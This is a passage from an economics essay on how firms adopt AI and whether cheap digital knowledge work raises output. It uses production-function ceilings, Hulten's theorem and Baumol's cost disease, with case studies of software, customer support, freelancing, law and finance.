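Firms with remote staff already keep much of their work in digital form, so they might find AI easier to adopt. Schubert (2025) tested this in *Organizational Technology Ladders* using American job advertisements up to September 2024. Advertisements in sectors with more remote jobs mentioned generative AI more often, but this alone proves little, because software companies have many remote jobs and also mention generative AI often.

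To isolate the effect of remote work, Schubert looked for firms whose local labour markets had pushed them towards it. Some competed for workers with employers that offered remote jobs, and others were in places with long commutes. Using these differences, Schubert estimates that a ten-percentage-point increase in a firm's remote share raised the share of its hiring that involved generative AI skills by at least 0.6 percentage points.

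Technical skill seems to explain this more than good remote management does. Firms that went remote hired more people who could manage data or build machine-learning systems, and the effect was stronger in firms that had already been hiring for technology skills. It was weaker in firms with more managerial skill. Schubert interprets this to mean that firms that struggle to manage people remotely gain more from automating their work.

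The evidence is reasonably good but indirect. Places with long commutes are often big cities with many AI specialists, although Schubert controls for each firm's industry and earlier technology skills. Job advertisements show which skills a firm wants, not whether its existing staff use AI. The relationship also runs the other way. After ChatGPT came out, the firms most exposed to generative AI cut remote hiring by about 19% relative to similar firms.

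### What holds firms back

**Data access.** An AI system can't use information that is locked in an old database or that only one employee knows. Anthropic's 2025 report suggested that access to the right information might limit complex business uses more than model ability does. Its 2026 survey is consistent with this. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When Anthropic asked users what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were judgement, knowledge of the situation, managing people and building trust. Much of what an experienced employee knows is not in any file, although workers may also be biased about their own importance.

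**Security.** Giving an agent more information also creates risks. An agent that can read email and customer records might send them to the wrong person, or follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. A firm can reduce these risks by restricting what the agent can see, but then the agent lacks some of the information it needs.

**Liability.** If an AI system gives a client bad advice, the firm is usually still responsible. It may therefore pay a person to check every result, which removes much of the saving. The drug refill example fits this explanation, but there is little direct evidence of how much liability or security slows adoption overall. (Some sectors also have licensing rules that restrict who can do the work.)

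**Redesigning work.** Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), an article about the study, reports that some companies, for example, let one person handle a whole process, while others moved staff to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code.

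Most uses were less ambitious. Of about 100 pieces of AI-built software that the researchers could classify, 80% automated tasks that people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets. The companies are all Anthropic customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, so these figures are weak evidence about the average firm.

Reorganising is difficult whoever starts it. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), from MIT's Industrial Performance Center, calls the first stage of adoption "try everything" and distinguishes projects imposed by management from those started by employees. In Anthropic's interviews, projects imposed by management made some workers fear for their jobs or worry about surveillance, and the experts needed to make a new process work sometimes resisted it. Enthusiastic employees caused different problems. At one firm they flooded the IT department with AI-written requests,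 including a seven-page set of instructions.

**Management attention.** Someone has to give agents work, answer their questions and read what they produce. The most detailed evidence comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. At the same reading speed, twice as much output would take the whole week.

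Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents rather than reading everything. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for a person. If so, an infinitely fast model would remove at most a fifth of the delays. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

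Anthropic is an extreme case because its staff know the technology unusually well and have strong reasons to use it. Few companies face this shortage of attention yet, but it is likely to become more common as agents spread. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, despite the delays, so the shortage limits the gains but does not eliminate them.

### The productivity J-curve

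Reorganising a firm costs money before it brings any benefit. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises. The dip comes partly from how statisticians measure output. They count a machine that a firm builds for its own use as an investment. But when staff spend a year designing a better way to work, statisticians count their wages as a cost and usually don't count the new process as output.

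Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a month. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI for a year, and monthly output falls to 90. When the ten return to production, all 100 workers make 1.15 units a month each. Measured output per worker falls by 10% during the redesign, then rises by 28%, from 0.90 to 1.15. The lasting improvement is 15%, so the statistics understate the firm's productivity during the investment and overstate the gain afterward.

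The J-curve is a plausible reason why gains could be slow to appear in national statistics, but it also lets someone who expects large gains interpret weak productivity as the bottom of the curve for years. A better test is whether firms are investing in retraining staff, connecting their data and changing roles, which makes later gains more likely. There is little reason to expect a surge if they have only bought chatbot subscriptions. Anthropic's interviews contain examples of both reorganisation and simple automation, but they are not enough to tell which is more common across the economy.

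### Electric motors and how fast AI might spread

The usual historical comparison is with factories' switch to electricity, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before.

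The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. This change took decades. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for machinery in American factories in 1899 and passed half about 20 years later. Manufacturing productivity grew rapidly in the 1920s.

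A company that uses AI to write the same weekly report faster is like the owner who replaced only the engine. It might gain more by asking why anyone needs the report, or by letting its reader query the data directly.

AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, because most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, so firms don't have to wait for new buildings or wiring. Employees can also start using AI without waiting for the firm to reorganise. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that no other major technology of the last hundred years had caught on as quickly in the United States.

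AI can also help install itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a coding agent can connect two databases or build a tool for a sales team that has no programmers. Many of the companies in Anthropic's interviews already use it this way. People may also learn to use AI quickly. The Economic Index found that users with at least six months' experience had a success rate about 10% higher than others, although users who had no success may have stopped using Claude.

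Most of this evidence is about how quickly people start using AI, whereas the long delay with electricity came from rebuilding factories to use it. Reorganising an office should be faster than rebuilding a factory, and new firms can organise around AI from the start. But firms also have to agree on who is responsible for an AI agent's mistakes and persuade experts to change how they work, and AI can't easily speed up either. Reorganising around AI will probably take years rather than decades in small software companies, and much longer in large organisations with old systems and many people who have to approve each change.

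## How to calculate whether cheap knowledge work raises output

If firms overcome these obstacles and digital knowledge work becomes almost free, a sector's output might multiply or barely change. The result depends largely on how much of the sector's costs went to digital work, and on how well more digital work can make up for a shortage of other inputs. Economists combine the two in a standard formula.

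### The production function

In the earlier example of the house-building firm, no number of extra plans could replace a missing crew. Other inputs replace each other easily, as gas and electric heating do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If the price of digital work falls 1% relative to other inputs, firms use about σ% more of it relative to those inputs. At σ = 0.5, a 10% fall in price leads firms to use only about 5% more, so digital work's share of their spending falls. At σ = 1 the share stays the same, and when σ is greater than 1 it rises.

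The constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ is the same however much of each input a firm uses. The function turns the amount of each input into a contribution, adds the contributions using weights, and turns the sum back into output. With Y for output, D for digital work, R for all other inputs and a for the weight on digital work:

Y = [a·D^ρ + (1 − a)·R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

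At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = a/D + (1 − a)/R

This works like a journey in two stages. Speeding up the first stage shortens the journey, but the total time cannot fall below the time the second stage takes.

The value of σ determines what an unlimited supply of digital work can do:

- Below 1, both inputs are essential, and unlimited digital work still leaves output finite. The house-building firm is the extreme case, with σ = 0.
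- At 1, every doubling of digital work raises output by the same percentage, so output has no upper limit.
- Above 1, a sector could in principle produce using digital work alone.

### The ceiling on output

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so D^ρ shrinks towards zero as D grows. The first term in the sum disappears and only the term for the other inputs remains. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals that input's share of total cost. If digital work has a cost share of s, the remaining term is therefore 1 − s of the old sum, which gives:

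new output / old output = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives this ceiling for the whole economy. The table applies the production function to a hypothetical sector that spends 34% of its costs on digital work. It shows output as a multiple of its old level when only the sector's digital work increases.

| σ | Twice the digital work | Ten times | Unlimited |
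|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.90 | 5.27 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 2.19 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.30 | 3.01 | No ceiling |

The value of σ makes a modest difference to output if digital work only doubles, but output depends almost entirely on σ if digital work becomes unlimited. Raising σ from 0.8 to 0.9 would lift the ceiling from about 5 times the old output to 42 times, and few measurements are precise enough to distinguish those two values reliably. A high ceiling may also be unreachable in practice. At σ = 0.8, the sector would need about 2,700 times as much digital work to quadruple its output.

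The ceiling could be too low for two reasons. The first is that σ tends to be higher over long periods, because firms can change how they produce. Jones and Tonetti similarly argue that capital and labour replace each other more easily once firms can switch whole tasks from people to machines.

The formula also holds all other inputs fixed, so it assumes that the people who used to do the digital work add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to the sector's other work and were as productive as the people already there, the other inputs would grow by 52%, and at σ = 0.5 output would rise to 2.30 times its old level instead of 1.52 times. That is too optimistic for most sectors because retraining takes time, for example for a translator to become an electrician, but some of this movement would happen over a decade.

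### Unlimited software

Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to software. Software is about 2% of GDP, so he concludes that having infinite software today would make us just 2% richer.

The answer of 2% requires σ to be about 0.5. Jones and Tonetti calculate that even an infinite amount of the automated work would raise output by only 0.7% at σ = 0.25 and 6% at σ = 0.75. At 0.3, the value they prefer, the formula gives 0.9%.

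The 2% cost share may be too low. Jones and Tonetti base it on the publishing industries, which include software companies but not the programmers who write in-house software at banks and retailers. A higher share would raise the gain, but even with a share of 5% and σ = 0.5, the economy would be only about 5% richer.

A more serious objection is that people would find new uses for software. Programmers currently cost too much for a small shop to commission its own stock-control system, or for anyone to write a program for only ten users. Some new software would also replace other inputs, for instance by letting a warehouse run with fewer staff. The calculation leaves out these changes because it assumes that software's role in the economy stays the same.

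Jones and Tonetti have a partial answer. Their model has a fixed set of tasks, but people can invent new ways to do them. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. New software can enter the model as a better way to do an old task. Jones and Tonetti report that a version in which people invent entirely new goods gave many of the same predictions. But the unlimited-software example includes neither kind of invention, because it leaves every other task unchanged.

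Critics expect those other tasks to change quickly. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that firms would aim their research at whichever tasks became bottlenecks, since improving those would be most profitable. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment, unlike the slow-growing human workforce in Jones and Tonetti's model. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade.

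These are good objections to a forecast of slow growth, but they don't show that the ceiling formula is wrong. If robots soon do the physical work, the economy grows because R grows, and cheap software is only part of the reason. Growth would still have other limits. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one, and Timothy Taylor points out on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026), that AI will not create more land or natural resources. The 2% seems a reasonable estimate of the gain from having more of today's software, but it is probably too low as a forecast of the gain from what people would do with free software over twenty years.

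### Hulten's theorem for small improvements

For a small enough improvement, economists don't need to know σ at all. Under a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978, the effect on the whole economy depends only on the size of the improvement and the sales of the producers who make it:

% change in total output = (producers' sales / GDP) × % change in their productivity

If producers whose sales equal 2% of GDP become 10% more productive, total output rises by about 0.2%. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains why these two numbers are enough. In a perfectly competitive economy, all buyers of a good place the same value on one more unit of it. Moving a little of the good from one use to another therefore gains nothing, so only the direct saving raises output. This calculation fails if firms have enough market power to charge well above their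 costs, because sales then no longer measure what an extra unit is worth.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies a version of the theorem to AI by multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For instance, if AI cut costs by 20% on tasks that make up 5% of GDP, productivity would rise by about 1%. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this approach leaves out the most important effects, such as faster research.

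The theorem can also mislead when changes are large. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with electricity production, each of which had sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. A 1% loss of productivity in either would do about the same harm. But losing most of the country's electricity would be far worse than losing most of Walmart, because shoppers can go to other shops but few firms can work without power.

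For example, as the supply of oil fell in the 1970s, its price rose so much that oil sales went from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. The same percentage drop in supply would therefore have reduced world output about four times as much in 1980 as in 1972. Accounting for this change raises Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the oil shocks' impact from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

When an essential input becomes plentiful, the reverse happens, and each further improvement adds less to output. In the invented sector above, with σ = 0.5, ten times as much digital work reduces its cost share from 34% to about 5%. Someone who kept using the original 34% would predict that output more than doubles, but it rises by 44%. Hulten's theorem is therefore better suited to estimating what a slightly better AI system adds this year than to estimating the effect of making digital work nearly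 free, which it does poorly.

### Baumol's cost disease

A sector that improves quickly can shrink as a share of the economy while one that hardly improves takes up more of it. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) uses a horn quintet as an example of work that hardly improves. A half-hour performance takes five players a total of two and a half hours, and the audience would object if the players tried to reduce that time.

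Now suppose that factory workers become twice as productive and their wages double. The labour cost of each factory good stays the same. But musicians' wages must also rise, or people would stop becoming musicians, so if those wages double too, a concert costs twice as much as before. This is Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying goods and concerts in the same proportions, more and more of the workforce has to perform concerts, and growth slows towards zero. (The name is a little unfair, since a society in this position can afford more of both than it could before.)

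Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Machines make automated goods cheaper, but if σ between goods is below 1, people don't buy enough extra to offset the lower price, so spending shifts to goods that are still expensive. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this shift toward slow-improving sectors took 20 percentage points off American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014.

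Agriculture is the clearest case. American farms employed close to half of the workforce in the early 20th century, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. GAO's *U.S. Agriculture* reports that farming's share of GDP fell from 3.9% in 1960 to 1.4% in 1992, and the USDA Economic Research Service's *What is agriculture's share of the overall U.S. economy?* puts it at about 0.8% in 2023. If these shares roughly stand in for sales, a 10% rise in farm productivity would have added about 0.4% to GDP in 1960 but would add less than 0.1% now. The share fell partly because of low substitution and partly because people spend a smaller part of their income on food as they get richer. Farming is still important despite its small share, since people would go hungry if the harvest failed.

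Computing is a closer comparison for AI. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of business income going to computers rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. A σ below 1 would produce such a fall. The earlier rise suggests that new uses can outpace falling prices for some years, and AI may now be at a similar stage.

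The benefits of cheap inputs may still be large in both cases, because the income share measures what the owners of computers earn, and much of the benefit goes to people who pay less for computing than it is worth to them. But both cases give reason to expect that if digital work becomes very cheap, it will eventually make up a smaller share of the economy, while care, building and other in-person work will make up a larger one.

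### How buyers respond to lower prices

The ceiling formula holds a sector's other inputs fixed, but a single sector can usually hire more people and buy more equipment if customers will buy the extra output. How much more they will buy depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Take a sector that uses its inputs in fixed proportions and passes on all its savings to buyers. If digital work was a share s of its costs and becomes free, the price falls to 1 − s of its old level. If ε is the same at every price, sales rise by a factor of:

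(1 − s)^(−ε)

The table shows this factor for two cost shares. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real sector.

| ε | Digital work is 10% of costs | Digital work is 70% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 6.09 |

If demand responds equally to price in both sectors, free digital work raises output by 17% in the first and multiplies it by about six in the second. How strongly demand responds matters little in the first sector because its price barely falls. In the second, it affects both how much output grows and whether total revenue rises. Buyers there spend 83% more than before if ε = 1.5, but 45% less if ε = 0.5, even though they still get nearly twice as much.

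The figure of six assumes that the sector can get six times as much of everything else at the old price. If it needs experienced surgeons or land in central London, the price of those will rise and sales will grow by less. But firms that can use free digital work to reduce their use of other inputs will cut their prices further. With a 70% cost share and σ = 0.5, costs would fall to 9% of their old level rather than 30%. ε is also unlikely to stay constant over such large price falls. A company might commission three times as many translations at a third of the price, but further price cuts will have little effect once it has translated everything that people want to read.

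Demand also affects sectors that AI does not make cheaper. Baumol expected that activities with ever-rising costs would shrink if buyers could do without them, as had happened with fine handmade pottery. If buyers insist on them, as with higher education, these activities take a growing share of people's incomes. But Baumol also noted that recordings and broadcasts had become close substitutes for live performance and were vastly more productive. A service that seems impossible to automate may therefore lose customers to a substitute that is easy to automate.

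### A test for a sector

These calculations suggest four questions to ask about any sector:

1. What share of its costs goes to digital work? This should include digital work that the sector buys from others, such as legal advice or accounting, as well as its own staff's. If the share is 5%, free digital work cannot cut the price by much unless it also replaces other inputs.

2. How easily can digital work replace the other inputs? One clue is what happened when digital tools got cheaper in the past. If firms went on to spend a larger share of their budgets on them, σ may be above 1 in that sector, or the firms may have found new uses. An estimate for the whole economy is a poor guide here. Baqaee and Farhi note that different sectors usually complement each other, while firms within a sector usually compete to replace one another.

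3. How much more would people buy at a lower price? A long list of customers who want the product but can't afford it is a good sign. Demand is likely to be weaker if people need a fixed amount, such as one tax return a year.

4. Where does work queue? As with the builder's unused plans, faster digital work adds little if the queue is at another step. Jones points out that scarce steps earn high returns, so high pay or high prices at one step can also help to locate the bottleneck, although they may instead reflect a monopoly or a rule that keeps competitors out. It is also worth finding the step that would become the next bottleneck, since it limits how much the sector gains from removing the first.

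## Sectors whose main input is digital work

Software, customer support, freelance services, law and finance mostly pay people to work at a computer. By Dingel and Neiman's count, people could do 76% of jobs in finance and insurance entirely from home, and a similar share in professional services. Free digital work could therefore cut costs a lot in all five sectors. The sectors differ much more in how many extra customers lower prices would bring and in where work gets held up.

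### Software

Nearly all the labour in a software company is digital. Dubach (2026), in a blog post on coding tools, puts writing code at only 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. Much of the rest is working out requirements, reviewing code and testing it.

The first controlled trials of AI in programming tested GitHub Copilot, which originally suggested code as a programmer typed. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, developers with Copilot finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster than a control group. The other followed 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found an average gain of 26%. Junior developers got most of it, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing measurable. Results for single companies could be lower. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding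 Era* (2026) cites increases of 12.9% to 21.8% in weekly pull requests at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it.)

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got a very different result from experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The abstract of the first trial, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes 16 developers and 246 tasks, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet as the main models. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools:

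| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, but the trial probably understates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

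A few missing tasks like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no effect.

Evidence from 2026 is more positive but less rigorous. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January. The researchers used data on colleagues who never used the tools to predict how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted over the next four months, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading. This gain was on top of any benefit from the older AI tools that Microsoft's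 staff already had.

Engineers chose whether to adopt, so part of the 24% may reflect what else they were doing at the time. The researchers tried a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, which is reassuring. But they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and merged pull requests are an imperfect measure because splitting work into small pieces raises the count. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across the research on coding assistants. A typical study uses five, so even careful studies are hard to compare.

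Current agents probably speed up most programmers, but nobody has measured well by how much. The next question is whether people get more software.

Sensor Tower figures reported in Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* show that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 235,800, up 84% from a year earlier. TechSpot reports almost 560,000 new apps for the first half of 2026, which implies about 324,000 in the second quarter, and says most of them appear to be low in quality. The number of apps can double without users spending any more time or money on them, so demand is probably the limit for simple consumer apps.

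Inside companies, the limit is more often the work around the code. If coding takes 25% to 35% of the total effort and becomes twice as fast, the same staff can produce 14% to 21% more. If coding becomes free, they can produce 33% to 54% more:

1 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33 and 1 / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.54

Dubach argues that requirements, review and testing now hold teams back, and cites research by the DORA programme that links AI adoption to both faster delivery and less stable software. This argument fits Anthropic's interviews, in which some companies had moved staff to code review. Agents can also write tests and review code, so the 54% ceiling will rise as companies trust them to do more of this, until people mainly decide what to build.

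### Customer support

Customer support is also mostly digital work, since agents answer questions by chat, email or phone while looking up records. The best-known study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025), examined an AI assistant that a software company introduced to its support agents in stages. This let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which agents could ignore. Across 5,172 agents, those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

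The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family, so these numbers are out of date. They also come from a setting where a person handled every chat with the assistant's help. If the number of chats stays the same, a 15% productivity gain reduces the hours needed by 13%. AI that resolves chats alone can reduce those hours much more.

Companies' own reports from 2024 and 2025 show both the savings and their limits. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant handled two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had used AI agents to help cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells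 such agents, so it has a reason to publicise the cut. Staff hours also fall by a smaller proportion than the share of chats that AI resolves, because the cases left for people usually take longer, as in the earlier example of insurance claims.

Making customer support cheaper probably won't increase output much. People contact support because something has gone wrong, and few would do so more often just because it cost less to provide. Some customers do go unserved now because they give up while on hold, or need help at night or in a language the company doesn't cover. Once AI has met that demand, further automation would mostly reduce costs and jobs. Better AI could even reduce contacts by fixing the faults that customers complain about.

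### Freelance and creative services

Clients on freelance platforms can stop buying a service without dismissing anyone, so changes in demand show up quickly. An early study of 1.4 million listings, described in The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, found that demand for easily automated work fell an average of 21% relative to manual-intensive work after ChatGPT's launch.

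The decline has continued. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports a count of more than 2.2 million projects on the platform Upwork in 2025. Listings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% across the whole market. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

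These figures measure how much writing and translation clients buy from freelancers, not how much gets done. A shop owner who translates a leaflet with a chatbot doesn't post a job listing, so total output may well have risen while the freelance market shrank.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines whether money once spent on freelancers went to AI instead, using payment records from Ramp, a company that helps businesses manage their spending. Stevens works at Ramp, which benefits from evidence that firms can save money by changing what they buy. The study covers thousands of firms that paid for freelancers through online marketplaces in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

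Stevens then compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had not. Among the heaviest users, each dollar less spent on freelancers was associated with only $0.03 more spent on AI. For the next group, it was $0.30. Stevens takes the first figure as evidence that AI does the work at a twentieth of the cost or less.

That conclusion is too strong. Firms often hire a freelancer for one project and then stop, so firms chosen because they were paying freelancers in 2022 would probably have spent less on them by 2025 even without AI. Stevens also notes that the heaviest users already had unusually high freelance spending in late 2021, before ChatGPT, which makes their later fall harder to interpret. The study includes what firms paid two AI companies, but not the wages of employees who now write the prompts and fix the results. The share of spending going to AI also rose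 by more than five times as much as the share going to freelancers fell, so most AI spending must have replaced something else or paid for new work. The records are good evidence that firms moved money away from freelancers, but they only weakly support an estimate of how cheaply AI replaced them.

A joint study by OpenAI and Upwork gives a more cheerful view of the work that remains. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in November 2026, describes shifting demand, new combinations of skills and larger budgets for projects that involve AI. Both companies have an interest in this result, since OpenAI would like AI to create work and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports the main numbers, which compare listings of the same type and month:

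| Measure | AI-related work compared with other work |
|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price projects | 52% higher |
| Posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | 41% more |

The three rows come from different sets of contracts, so they can't be multiplied. But they suggest that AI-related projects pay more mainly because they are bigger. A freelancer who moves into this work gets longer contracts at almost the same hourly rate. The study doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because clients with large, complicated projects may be more likely to mention AI.

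Elsewhere, prices seem to be under pressure. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total earnings in that category rose by about 65%. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) studies 49,610 Upwork freelancers up to March 2026. In the jobs most exposed to AI, a freelancer's education, experience and reputation became 7.8% less important for predicting who got hired, and price became 1.1% more important. Demand also moved towards cheaper workers. These changes are small but were still growing at the end of the period, and the data leave out people who had closed their accounts.

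Agents still fail most projects on the Remote Labor Index, so most of the decline so far has probably come from simpler work that clients can do themselves with a chatbot. Some of that work later returns to freelancers because the AI's output needs fixing. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, describes growing demand for these repairs and freelancers' complaints that clients offer too little for them.

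### Law

Legal work divides fairly cleanly into producing documents and waiting for other people. Researching precedents, reviewing evidence, and drafting contracts and court filings are digital work. Faster drafting doesn't shorten the wait for a hearing, a client's decision, the other side's reply or a regulator's approval. If a lawsuit takes 24 months and two of them are spent preparing documents, doing that work instantly shortens the lawsuit to 22 months. The client's bill could fall by a much larger percentage, because lawyers charge for the drafting and not for the waiting.

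A lawyer also has to take responsibility for the result. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Someone who could lose their licence will keep checking AI's work as long as such errors are possible. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists this kind of accountability among the reasons that people may stay essential in jobs whose tasks AI can do.

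Whether cheap legal work raises output depends on what people use it for. Many individuals and small firms go without a lawyer because of the price. A sound explanation of a lease helps a tenant, and a clear contract helps two small companies, without anyone going to court. Demand for this kind of advice could grow a lot.

Courts have a fixed number of judges, so if more productive lawyers file more lawsuits, the queue moves from the lawyers' offices to the court. Imagine a court that receives and decides 1,000 cases a year. If cheaper drafting raises the number of new cases to 1,200 a year, and the court still decides 1,000, the backlog grows by 200 a year. After five years, a new case waits a year longer than it used to.

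Some of the extra claims would still do good. A credible threat to sue may persuade a landlord to return a deposit, and better-prepared parties may settle sooner. Courts could also use AI to sort filings and summarise evidence. But as long as the law requires a judge to hear and decide a case, the number of judges will limit how many disputes reach a judgment.

### Finance and accounting

Accountants record transactions, reconcile accounts, and prepare tax returns and financial reports, nearly all on a computer. The delays come from missing invoices, clients who don't answer questions, and auditors who must sign the accounts and can lose their licence over them.

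Demand is the tighter limit for routine accounting. Households won't file more tax returns just because preparing them becomes cheaper, so customers' spending would fall by almost as much as the price. Demand for advice has more room to grow. A restaurant that now sees its accounts once a year might want a weekly cash forecast if it cost almost nothing.

The employment record supports both possibilities. The number of accounting clerks fell in Autor and Thompson's study, while the wider accounting industry grew despite the high odds of automation that Frey and Osborne gave it. Software took over much of the basic bookkeeping, but clients kept buying other services.

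Bank lending is often limited by capital or by a shortage of trustworthy borrowers. Suppose a bank has $100 million of its own capital and regulators require $10 of capital for every $100 it lends. It can lend at most $1 billion, even if AI reviews every application in a minute. Faster reviews save staff time and give customers quicker answers, but they increase lending only if the bank was below its limit because reviews were slow or too expensive for small loans. This is plausible for small-business lending.

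### Contests for a fixed prize

Some digital work helps one person or firm mainly at the expense of another. Lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit prepare arguments, rival brands advertise to the same customers, and traders try to react to news before other traders do. If only one side gets better AI, that side wins more often, but the gains can cancel out if both sides get it.

Economists have a simple model of such contests. Say two companies are fighting over $1 million, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal work. If both pay the same price for that work, their shares of the work equal their shares of the spending. A company that spends *s*₁ against a rival's *s*₂ then expects to gain:

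$1,000,000 × *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂) − *s*₁

A side in a lawsuit will keep spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. When both sides do this, each spends $250,000 and wins half the time. The price of legal work doesn't affect either result. If AI makes the work ten times cheaper, each side still spends $250,000 and still has an even chance of winning, but it buys ten times as much research and drafting, and the judge has ten times as much to read.

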